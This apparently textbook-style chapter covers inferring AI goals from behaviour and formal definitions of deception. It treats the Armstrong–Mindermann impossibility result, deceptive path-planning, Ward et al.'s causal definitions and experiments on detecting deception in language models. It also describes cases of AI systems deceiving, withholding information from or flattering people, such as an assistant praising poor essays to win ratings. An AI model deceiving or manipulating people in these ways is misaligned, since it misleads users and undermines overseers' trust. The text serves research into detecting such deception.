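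The same trick works for any planner. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R).$$

A rational planner therefore always has a perverse counterpart with the opposite goal and the same behaviour. More generally, for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The fixed planner is enough to prove this, and Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial.

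The network has four deterministic policies. A planner that handles only the three goals in the table assigns one policy to each, so there are $4^3=64$ such planners. For each goal, exactly 16 of them produce the thermostat's policy. If an observer considers all 64 equally likely, seeing that policy therefore doesn't change the probabilities she assigns to the three goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other well-known ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which actions are best. Two goals may have the same best actions in one environment but different ones in another, so an observer can distinguish them by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. The perverse twin, however, behaves identically in every environment. If the mouse on ice hated cheese and planned perversely, it would behave the same way in every experiment.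 The maximum entropy score has the same ambiguity, because a model policy with rationality parameter $\beta$ and utility $U$ is identical to one with $-\beta$ and $-U$.

An assistant that acts on someone's behalf can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted rewards, by Tom Everitt and others, to show that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the assistant chooses once between "on" and "off", and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The worst possible regret is 2, when the assistant picks an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Always choosing "on" risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0 in the same case, so its regret is 1, and no policy guarantees less.

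The ambiguity also affects how an observer interprets a change of mind. Suppose someone buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have given her a new desire that she then planned well to satisfy, or her desires may be unchanged and such advertisements may disrupt her planning. Both explanations fit everything she does. An assistant that accepted the first explanation could raise its score by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy.

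### Why simplicity does not decide

Armstrong and Mindermann claim that this impossibility result holds even if the observer prefers simple explanations, although such a preference usually eliminates results of this kind. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its description complexity $K(p,R)$.

Reversing both signs takes only a short instruction, so the complexities of $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ differ by at most a small constant. Simplicity is no better at excluding explanations that explain nothing. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

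- the fixed planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything
- the greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise
- the anti-greedy planner, with the negation of that reward

All three are therefore at most a constant more complex than the simplest possible explanation. The constant depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could have a one-character name for the true pair. The proof assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as negating a function or picking the largest number take little code.

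Even a small constant can matter. If a pair's weight is $2^{-K}$ and the two minus signs add ten bits, an observer will favour the rational planner over the anti-greedy one by 1,024 to 1. This preference comes entirely from her choice of language. In a language designed for minimisation, the anti-greedy planner might be the shorter one. Observing behaviour never changes the odds, because both pairs predict it perfectly.

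Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation of human behaviour that people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation would have to quantify all such effects. The policy alone doesn't determine how to do this, since judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals. If the policy takes 10,000 bits, a degenerate pair 10,020 and an acceptable pair 10,200, then a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pair by $2^{180}$ to 1.

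This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by such examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. It is less convincing for systems without complicated biases. For a perfect player of a board game with simple rules, an acceptable explanation is "search every line of play and try to win", which may be about as short as any other. The explanations then tie on simplicity, so simplicity still doesn't identify the goal.

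Penalizing computing time does not help, because the fixed planner only runs the policy and so takes hardly any more time than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is as simple as possible. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then construct new degenerate pairs, for instance by using the fixed planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

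For predicting a system whose whole policy is known, the perverse twin is just a different way of writing the same thing. An engineer can likewise program a heater to maximise comfort or to minimise discomfort, and the second version doesn't imply that the heater wants discomfort. The choice matters when someone wants to help the system achieve its goal or correct its planning. If engineers replaced the anti-greedy planner in the table with a greedy one but kept the goal of discomfort, the network would start heating warm rooms.

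### Assuming the wrong planner

In practice, researchers choose a planner in advance. Early methods selected the reward function under which the observed policy outperformed all others by the widest margin. Most later methods assume noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. This assumption allows only random mistakes.

Suppose a woman presses the snooze button on 90% of mornings. With noisy rationality,

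$$\frac{P(\text{snooze})}{P(\text{get up})}=e^{\,U(\text{snooze})-U(\text{get up})},$$

so the difference in utility is $\ln 9\approx2.2$ in favour of sleeping. A thousand mornings would narrow this to between about 2.0 and 2.4. But suppose her planner has a bias and adds 3.2 to the value of whatever is comfortable right now. The true difference is then $2.2-3.2=-1.0$, which means that she would rather get up. More data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

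In their 2023 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate call such errors misspecification. One remedy is to infer the bias along with the goal. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for discounting that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Their approach should help with the snooze button, but only because someone thought of that bias beforehand. A more flexible method, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider a promising first attempt, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes.

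### Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that a utility function can be assigned from behaviour alone. She writes that Armstrong and Mindermann consider this essentially impossible. She conjectures, informally, that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. The conjecture uses her measure $g$, which is high when every policy that achieves a goal equally well is much more complex than the goal and prior together.

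The first formal version starts with any utility function $U$ and prior $\zeta$ of finite complexity, and any tolerance $\epsilon>0$. It claims that there is a finite threshold $g$ with the following property. If a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ for $(U,\zeta)$, and also for another pair $(\tilde U,\tilde\zeta)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\tilde\pi^*}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi^*}[U]-\epsilon,$$

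where $\pi^*$ is any optimal policy for $(U,\zeta)$ and $\tilde\pi^*$ any optimal policy for $(\tilde U,\tilde\zeta)$. In other words, an observer who attributes the wrong pair to the system, and then does what is best for that pair, still obtains almost as much of $U$ as possible.

The formula doesn't require the two utility functions to be the same, so one reader objected that it can't be used to infer $U$. Kosoy replied that the aim is to find behaviour that serves $U$, whether or not the observer can identify $U$. If the observed policy is optimal, copying it is enough. She hopes for results about policies that are optimal only for a limited amount of computation, where an observer with more computing power could serve the same goal better.

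The perfect board-game player from earlier shows how her measure applies to the explanations that simplicity could not rule out. The least complex policy that does as well at winning takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the goal and prior take 300. Suppose the simplest policy of all, which always makes the first legal move, takes 10 bits.

| Goal attributed to the player | Cheapest policy that does at least as well | Cost of goal and prior | Difference |
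|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Lose | 10 | 300 | −290 |
| No preference | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make exactly the moves this player makes | 1,000 | 1,020 | −20 |

The last two rows use the default prior, which adds no penalty. "Lose" scores badly because any policy is at least as good at losing as the player's. The measure excludes the perverse twin because it attributes to a policy only goals that the policy achieves.

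Kosoy's conjecture is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The theorem allows any planner, including one that always makes the worst choice, whereas Kosoy considers only goals that a policy achieves better than any much simpler policy could. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this requirement of competence is a "normative assumption", which behaviour cannot confirm. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest. If Kosoy's conjecture is true, assuming competence is enough for sufficiently intelligent systems. The conjecture does not cover less intelligent systems, and nobody knows how intelligent a system must be or whether any human is intelligent enough.

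The two sides also disagree about human irrationality. Kosoy points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and act differently once they learn about it. A person's response to correction is part of her policy, so it might reveal her goal. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to a puzzle and changed some participants' minds. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their values. So a change in behaviour after an argument is good evidence about someone's goal only if the argument corrected her rather than misled her.

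Nobody has proved the conjecture. Kosoy soon said she thought the first formal version was false, though another might work. Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, has a new version about whether the utility functions themselves must agree. A reader asked in the comments whether one could change a utility function slightly, far from anything the optimal policy does. Kosoy agreed that one could, and that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false".

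For example, suppose the temperature network has a utility function that is never negative, and its optimal policy never opens the window during a frost. If we change the function so that every history in which the network has opened the window during a frost is worth 0, the same policy is still optimal. But if the network opened the window during a frost by mistake, closing it again would have higher utility than leaving it open under the original function, while both would be worth 0 under the changed one.

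Kosoy suggested some repairs. Another reader then proposed a counterexample to a version that compares the two utility functions only near a particular history. Roughly, let $n$ be the number of steps for which a run repeats the same action and response. The functions $1-2^{-n}$ and $1-3^{-n}$ both reward repeating that action for as long as possible, so with a suitable prior the same policy is optimal for both. Yet no change of zero point and unit turns one function into the other. The policy is very simple, so it is not highly goal-directed by Kosoy's measure. The reader suspected that the problem also affects highly goal-directed policies but found it hard to construct an example, so a repaired conjecture about those policies may still be true.

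### Predicting a system whose goal is known

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows a system's goal, and knows that it plans perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances, because she doesn't know its world model.

They assume the system is grounded in the environment where the observer has watched it, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct. If $P_d$ is the true distribution of all the variables after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ is the distribution the system's world model predicts, then $\hat P_d=P_d$ for every $d$. When someone then intervenes to fix a variable $Z$ at some value $z$, the system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible world models the system has.

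In one medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which has two possible levels. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works at each level. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types had before.

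| Type of patient | Already at the new blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, so B will cure at least 40% of patients and A at least 20%. The data do not show how the other 60% will respond at the new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the data exactly. In the first, A cures 20% of patients and B cures 80%, so a system with that model chooses B. In the second, A cures 80% and B cures 40%, so a system with that model chooses A.

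The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the system's world model. In the worst case for B, B cures only 40% of patients and A cures 80%, which gives B a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for A, A cures only 20% and B cures everyone, which gives A a gap of −0.8. Both gaps are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

Their first theorem generalises this reasoning. Let utility range from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be what the system observes before it decides. For each decision $d$, let $a_d$ be the probability that $c$ and $z$ occur together in the original environment, $b_d$ the probability that $Z$ has some value other than $z$, and $m_d$ the average utility in the cases with both $c$ and $z$. The system is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions $d$ and $d^*$ for which

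$$\frac{a_d\,m_d}{a_d+b_d}\ >\ \frac{a_{d^*}m_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have after the intervention, and the right-hand fraction is the highest that $d^*$ could have. The observer can therefore rule out $d^*$ if the left-hand fraction is larger. In the medical example, the system observes nothing before it decides, so both denominators equal 1. The left-hand fraction minus the right-hand one is $0.4-(0.2+0.6)=-0.4$ when $d$ is B, and $0.2-(0.4+0.6)=-0.8$ when $d$ is A.

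Much depends on how common the new condition was in the data. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the earlier patients had the new blood pressure, and that B cured all of them and A half. The worst-case gap for B would be

$$s-\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+1-s\right)=1.5s-1,$$

which is positive when $s$ is above two thirds. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that watching a system in several environments where it is grounded narrows the range of possible gaps. But if the system knows that some variable will behave differently but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data she has. She also can't tell from behaviour whether the system believes its decisions are fair, meaning that patients would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group.

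The observer may also be unsure of the goal. Suppose the system pursues its own notion of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure. The worst-case gaps are then no lower than −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and she can learn nothing about the system's choice from behaviour.

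These bounds cover every world model that fits the data, including implausible ones. A doctor might know enough about blood pressure to rule out one of the two models, and Bellot and colleagues show that mild assumptions about causal structure can tighten the bounds. To use the tighter bounds, the observer must also assume that the system's own model has the same structure.

### What would identify the goal

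Further experiments can reveal more of a system's world model. To find out which treatment the medical system prefers for patients on the second drug, an observer can watch it treat some in a simulation. Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers the whole causal model in this way, but it assumes the utility function is known, so it can't identify an unknown goal.

Knowing a network's goal in one task could help engineers infer its goal in another. Suppose they know that its goal in the first task is comfort, and they see it act like a thermostat. This rules out the anti-greedy planner. If the network uses the same planner in the second task, they can tell from its behaviour there whether its goal is to reach a certain outcome or avoid it. This assumes that the planner doesn't change between tasks, which may not hold for a network that has learned to conceal a goal.

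Access to the system's internals could also settle what its goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a full house of kings and tens. Only the two remaining tens can beat her. Her opponent, Bob, would be dealt them about once in 990 hands, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he does. The two goals are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases.

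Her algorithm would show which goal she has. To win money, it would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if this was above one half. To flatter Bob, it would estimate her chance from his behaviour and call if it was below one half. But an observer reading the algorithm has to know that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. The variables in a brain or a trained network don't have names, so researchers would have to work out what each one represents and how the system uses it. Levine suggests intervening on a network's inputs and activations as well as its environment, though he expects this to be harder.

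The training process is also a source of information about a network's goals, and a theory that predicted the goals from the training would be an important advance in AI safety, according to Levine. Such a theory could not assume that a network's goal is whatever its training rewarded. Some researchers have suggested explaining human biases as the best use of limited brains in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they "certainly" are not. The theory would therefore have to explain which of the many goals that fit the training data a network tends to learn.

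## Two formal definitions of deception

An observer who infers a system's goals from its behaviour has to assume something about how it plans, and a system that knows her assumption can exploit it. Masters and Sardina (2017) base a definition of deception on this idea in *Deceptive Path-Planning*. In their example, a convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five possible destinations. An observer will send an assassin as soon as she knows which one, so the convoy needs a route that hides its destination for as long as possible.

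### Hiding a destination

The observer judges each possible destination by how much closer the convoy has come to it. If $\text{optc}(m,n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $m$ to $n$, then for a start $s$, a possible goal $g$ and a current position $n$, the cost difference is

$$\text{costdif}(s,g,n)=\text{optc}(n,g)-\text{optc}(s,g).$$

A convoy that started 7 km from a hotel and is now 3 km away has a cost difference of −4 for that hotel. The observer considers a goal more probable the lower its cost difference is. A step is truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other goal. Otherwise, including when there is a tie, the step is deceptive.

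In an invented example, the streets form a square grid, and the convoy is going to the East Hotel, three blocks east and four blocks north of the start. The West Hotel is three blocks west and four north. Masters and Sardina's result determines only the order of the probabilities, so the example assumes that each goal's probability is proportional to $2^{-\text{costdif}}$. Each block of progress towards a hotel then doubles that hotel's weight.

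| Position | Cost difference, East Hotel | Cost difference, West Hotel | Probability of East Hotel | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Deceptive |
| One block east | −1 | +1 | 0.80 | Truthful |
| Four blocks north | −4 | −4 | 0.50 | Deceptive |
| Four north, one east | −5 | −3 | 0.80 | Truthful |
| Four north, two east | −6 | −2 | 0.94 | Truthful |
| West Hotel | −1 | −7 | 0.02 | Deceptive |
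| East Hotel | −7 | −1 | 0.98 | Truthful |

If the convoy drives east first and then north, it reveals its destination on the first block. If it drives north first and then east, the observer can't tell which hotel it is heading for during the first four blocks, although the route is just as short. It could also drive to the West Hotel and then across to the East Hotel, which takes 13 blocks instead of 7. Masters and Sardina call this "showing the false", because a wrong goal becomes more probable than the real one. They measure it by the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.97 at the West Hotel. The northern route only hides the truth, which they measure by the observer's uncertainty. At the northern corner this is one bit, the maximum for two goals.

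Every route has a last deceptive point, after which all steps are truthful. On both the northern route and the detour, it is the corner four blocks north of the start. Masters and Sardina compare routes by how much closer this point is to the real goal than the start is. Here the difference is $7-3=4$ blocks for both routes. If they counted the steps driven before this point instead, a convoy could raise its score by circling the West Hotel.

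They also calculate how close to its goal $g_r$ a convoy can get before the observer is bound to favour the right answer. Setting the two cost differences equal on the cheapest path between $g_r$ and a decoy $g'$ gives a distance of

$$\beta=\frac{\text{optc}(g_r,g')+\text{optc}(s,g_r)-\text{optc}(s,g')}{2}.$$

For the two hotels, this distance is $(6+7-7)/2=3$ blocks. No step closer than that can be deceptive, so the northern route stays deceptive for as long as any route can, without being any longer. With several decoys, the smallest value of $\beta$ applies.

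Masters and Sardina tried four planning methods on 50 problems set in computer-game maps, with three randomly placed decoys. They checked each route at various points before the distance at which deception becomes impossible.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to that distance | Deceptive 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| By way of the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
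| Through a late deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The method in the last row deceived the observer all the way, with a path only 15% longer than the shortest one. It took over 700 times as long to compute as the two methods above it, because the program calculated the probabilities during the search. Calculating them once in advance for a whole map would close this gap.

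### A naive observer

The definition depends on the observer's assumption that the convoy takes an efficient route to its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without some such assumption, she cannot rule out any goal. Her assumption also determines who counts as deceptive. A lost driver who wanders past the West Hotel on the way to the East Hotel takes deceptive steps without meaning to. The program that planned the shortest paths was not designed to deceive either, but 40% of its paths remained deceptive at the halfway mark.

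Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive, meaning she doesn't expect anyone to deceive her. She also considers only the convoy's current position. If the convoy reaches the West Hotel and leaves without stopping, a person would realise at once that the hotel was a decoy, but this observer keeps favouring it until the convoy is back at the northern corner.

An experienced observer can draw the opposite conclusion from the same step. Suppose she knows that 90% of convoys bound for the East Hotel set off westwards, but only half of those bound for the West Hotel do. When she sees one turn west, she gives the East Hotel a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.5)\approx0.64$, while the naive observer gives it 0.20, so the step is truthful for one observer and deceptive for the other. Masters and Sardina consider their assumptions reasonable for a first encounter but expect an observer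 who meets the same deceiver repeatedly to adapt.

Later research uses the same idea in other settings. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) applies it to systems that learn from rewards. According to *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), other methods balance the length of a route against its deviation towards false goals, but most plan a single path for one agent in surroundings that don't change. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers an observer who learns.

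The definition is more useful to the convoy than to the observer, because the observer can't classify a step without knowing the real goal, which she learns only when the convoy arrives.

### Belief and intention as behaviour

A lost driver isn't normally considered a deceiver, because they didn't choose their route to mislead anyone. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, make intention part of their definition of deception. They start from a philosophical account in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They then define belief and intention in terms of an agent's behaviour, so the definition can be applied to an AI system without settling whether it has a mind.

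A structural causal game is a causal model in which several agents, each with its own utility, make decisions. It relies on the definition of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different consequences, because the tests for belief and intention both depend on how an agent would have behaved in other circumstances.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella, but would have taken one if she had known it would rain, believes it will stay dry. If she never carries an umbrella in any weather, her behaviour reveals no belief about rain.

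An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason for its choice. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. In general, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ in the situations $W$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

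$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi\mid W}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative if, in the situations $W$, the variables $Y$ were guaranteed to turn out as they would have under $\pi$. Both $Y$ and $W$ must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the payment were guaranteed. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

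With these two definitions, an agent $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition if

- $S$ intends to bring about $T$'s decision,
- $T$ believes the proposition, and it is false, and
- $S$ does not believe the proposition.

### The war game

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a defender who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Only the defender knows which. The defender either defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

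Suppose the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. A weak defender gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. When the attacker sees a defence, there is a 90% chance that the defender is strong, so the attacker gets 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking.

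To test the defender's intention, we compare its policy with an honest one, under which it retreats whenever it is weak.

| Defender's policy | Attacker attacks after a retreat | Attacker never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Always defending is better than honesty by 0.1, but honesty would be better by 0.1 if the attacker were certain to hold back. The defender therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, and it intends the attacker's decision. The 2024 definition is more precise. Guaranteeing peace only when the defender is weak already raises the value of honesty to 3.0, so the smallest set of situations $W$ contains only those cases. A strong defender does not have this intention, because an honest policy would also have kept it safe.

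The attacker holds back, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, and it would attack if it knew the defender was weak. It therefore always believes the defender is strong, and this belief is false in 10% of games.

Finally, the defender does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on its strength. All three conditions hold whenever the defender is weak, so the definition correctly counts this as deception.

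This result is odd in two ways. First, by the same test, a weak defender does not believe that it is weak either, although it knows that it is. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs. Second, the attacker would hold back even if it knew the defender's exact policy, because the defender is more likely to be strong (0.9) than weak (0.1). We wouldn't normally say that someone who knowingly accepts a 10% chance of being wrong has been deceived. The definition gives this result because it treats belief as all or nothing, and Ward and colleagues note that a continuous measure might be more precise.

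### Mistakes, noise and silence

The three conditions exclude several ways of misleading someone by accident. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a submarine honestly reports a minefield's position, but noise garbles the message and a second submarine steers the wrong way. The sender wanted to influence the second submarine's course but did not intend the wrong turn, so this isn't deception. In another example, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time makes a sincere but wrong call. The umpire intends the player to accept the call but also believes it, so the last condition isn't met.

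*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives the group's earlier definition, which mentions neither belief nor intention. Roughly, $S$ has an incentive to deceive $T$ about a fact if three conditions hold. First, $T$ would have decided differently if $S$ had followed some other policy that was worse for $S$. Second, $S$ would not have this influence if $T$ could see the fact. Third, $T$ now acts differently from how $T$ would act on seeing the fact. $S$ need not gain anything from the influence, so the definition includes an AI system that guards a diamond and is rewarded only for precise predictions. The system reports the diamond's position in coordinates that its human operator can't understand, so the operator has to guess whether the diamond is still there. The system gains nothing from this guess. Under the 2023 definition, it does not intend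 the guess, so it does not deceive the operator.

Concealment is harder to separate from deception. In the 2022 paper, an AI system in a nuclear command centre can pass on a sealed intelligence report or withhold it. The AI's goal is to prevent a launch. The human commander gets 1 for the right decision, which is to launch if the report warns of an attack and hold back if it doesn't, and −1 for the wrong one. If the chance of a warning is 30%, the AI withholds the report and the commander holds back. The 2022 definition counts this as deception even though the AI doesn't know what the report contains. Ward and colleagues suggested that a definition based on honesty could exclude this case.

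The 2023 conditions don't seem to exclude this game, because all three hold if the report warned of an attack. The AI withheld the report to prevent a launch. The commander acts as though no attack were coming and would have launched if he had known otherwise, so he counts as falsely believing that there is no attack. The AI would have withheld the report whatever it said, so it does not count as believing that there is no attack.

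The commander counts as having a false belief partly because he has only two options. Holding back is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ to him on average. If he could also raise the alert level, and this were worth 0.5 whatever the report said, he would do that instead. He would then not be acting as though an attack were coming or as though it weren't, so the AI would have concealed information from him without deceiving him. The definition can separate deception from concealment only if the model gives the target a way to act on its uncertainty.

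The conditions also seem slightly too broad because they do not require $S$ to have caused the false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper offers a discount on umbrellas, and a customer buys one because it is cheap and because an old forecast has convinced her that it will rain. The shopkeeper wants the sale, knows the day will be dry and would offer the discount in any weather. This case meets all three conditions, though he has said nothing about the weather. Most people would say he took advantage of her mistake rather than deceived her. The philosophical account that the definition formalises does require the deceiver to cause the belief.

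Ward, Toni and Belardinelli developed the theory at greater length with Tom Everitt in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the theory's main definitions and results. In the theory, an agent can't believe both a proposition and its negation, have a false belief about something it directly observes, or intentionally cause an outcome it has no influence over.

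### Early experiments

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) turned the definition into a program in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The program checks every situation that can arise in a game and reports deception if all three conditions hold in any of them. They used this check in a method called shielding, which starts training from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy passes the check. They compared shielding with path-specific objectives, a method that prevents the learner from influencing the other player's decision during training.

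They tested both methods on the war game and on a guessing game. In the guessing game, the learner sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the other player bets on the number. The learner usually gains when the bet is correct, but in 10% of rounds it gains more if the bet is off by one. A player who follows the signal wins every bet against an honest learner and 90% of bets against a deceptive one. Without a signal, the player would win only a third, so it is better to keep trusting a learner who sometimes lies.

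| Training method | War game | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Honest, but learned nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Path-specific objectives failed in the guessing game because they removed both honest and dishonest influence, and the learner could earn rewards only by influencing the other player.

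These results show only that the definition is exact enough to program. Both games last a single step and are simple enough to solve by hand, and the other player's policy never changes. Sahbane and colleagues point out that checking every situation might be impossible in a larger game, and that shielding needs an honest policy to start from. The check also requires the complete causal model and the learner's utility function, which nobody has for a trained language model.

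In 2024, Ward and colleagues avoided the last problem with a purely behavioural test of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the system chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

They first applied the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right and collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

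They also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in short conversations. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended an aspirin. On this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

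Another conversation shows how easily the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives, but it's more likely that the extra sentence drew its attention to what the text was about. Guaranteeing an outcome in a prompt also gives the model new information, and the observer can't easily tell whether the guarantee or the information changed its behaviour.

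Later experiments have focused on dialogue. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a score called belief misalignment and reports that it matches people's judgements of deception better than four earlier measures. Training models to lower this score significantly reduced their deception.

### Functional definitions

Much of the recent research on language models defines deception without referring to intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. The definition comes from research on animal signals, where biologists call an insect's mimicry deceptive without asking whether the insect intends to deceive.

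This definition agrees with the 2023 one about many but not all cases. In the last row of the table, a bribed umpire thinks the ball was out and calls it in, but it really was in.

| Case | Definition with intention | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|
| A weak defender always defends | Deception | Deception |
| Noise garbles an honest message | Not deception, because the sender did not intend the wrong decision | Not deception, unless the sender happens to gain |
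| An umpire makes a sincere mistake | Not deception, because the umpire believes the call | Not deception, because the umpire and the player believe the same thing |
| A bribed umpire lies but happens to be right | Not deception, because the player's belief is true | Deception |

The best argument for dropping intention from the definition is that researchers don't know whether language models have any. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) gives this reason for choosing a functional definition. The survey warns that it remains uncertain whether a model's written reasoning reflects real intentions. A functional definition also suits anyone concerned mainly with harm, since a customer who loses her savings to a false statement loses the same amount whatever produced it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that a broad behavioural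 definition is useful for classifying risks, and cites one by Peter Park and colleagues that covers strategic play in games, flattery and people's malicious use of AI-generated text.

The same paper argues that such definitions are too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. A model may repeat a popular misconception simply because it was common in the training data. Deception would then be the wrong explanation, even if the falsehood misled people and someone profited.

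The difference also matters for predicting what a system will do next. Suppose an assistant praises every essay it reads, including those it judges to be poor, and its users give it high ratings as a result. Under the functional definition, it deceives them whether it praises essays out of habit, because people rewarded praise during training, or to get high ratings. One could test which by telling it that a user has already submitted the highest rating. If it then criticizes poor essays, it was praising them to get the rating. Training on honest reviews might remove the habit, but an assistant that acts to get high ratings could look for another way to get them.

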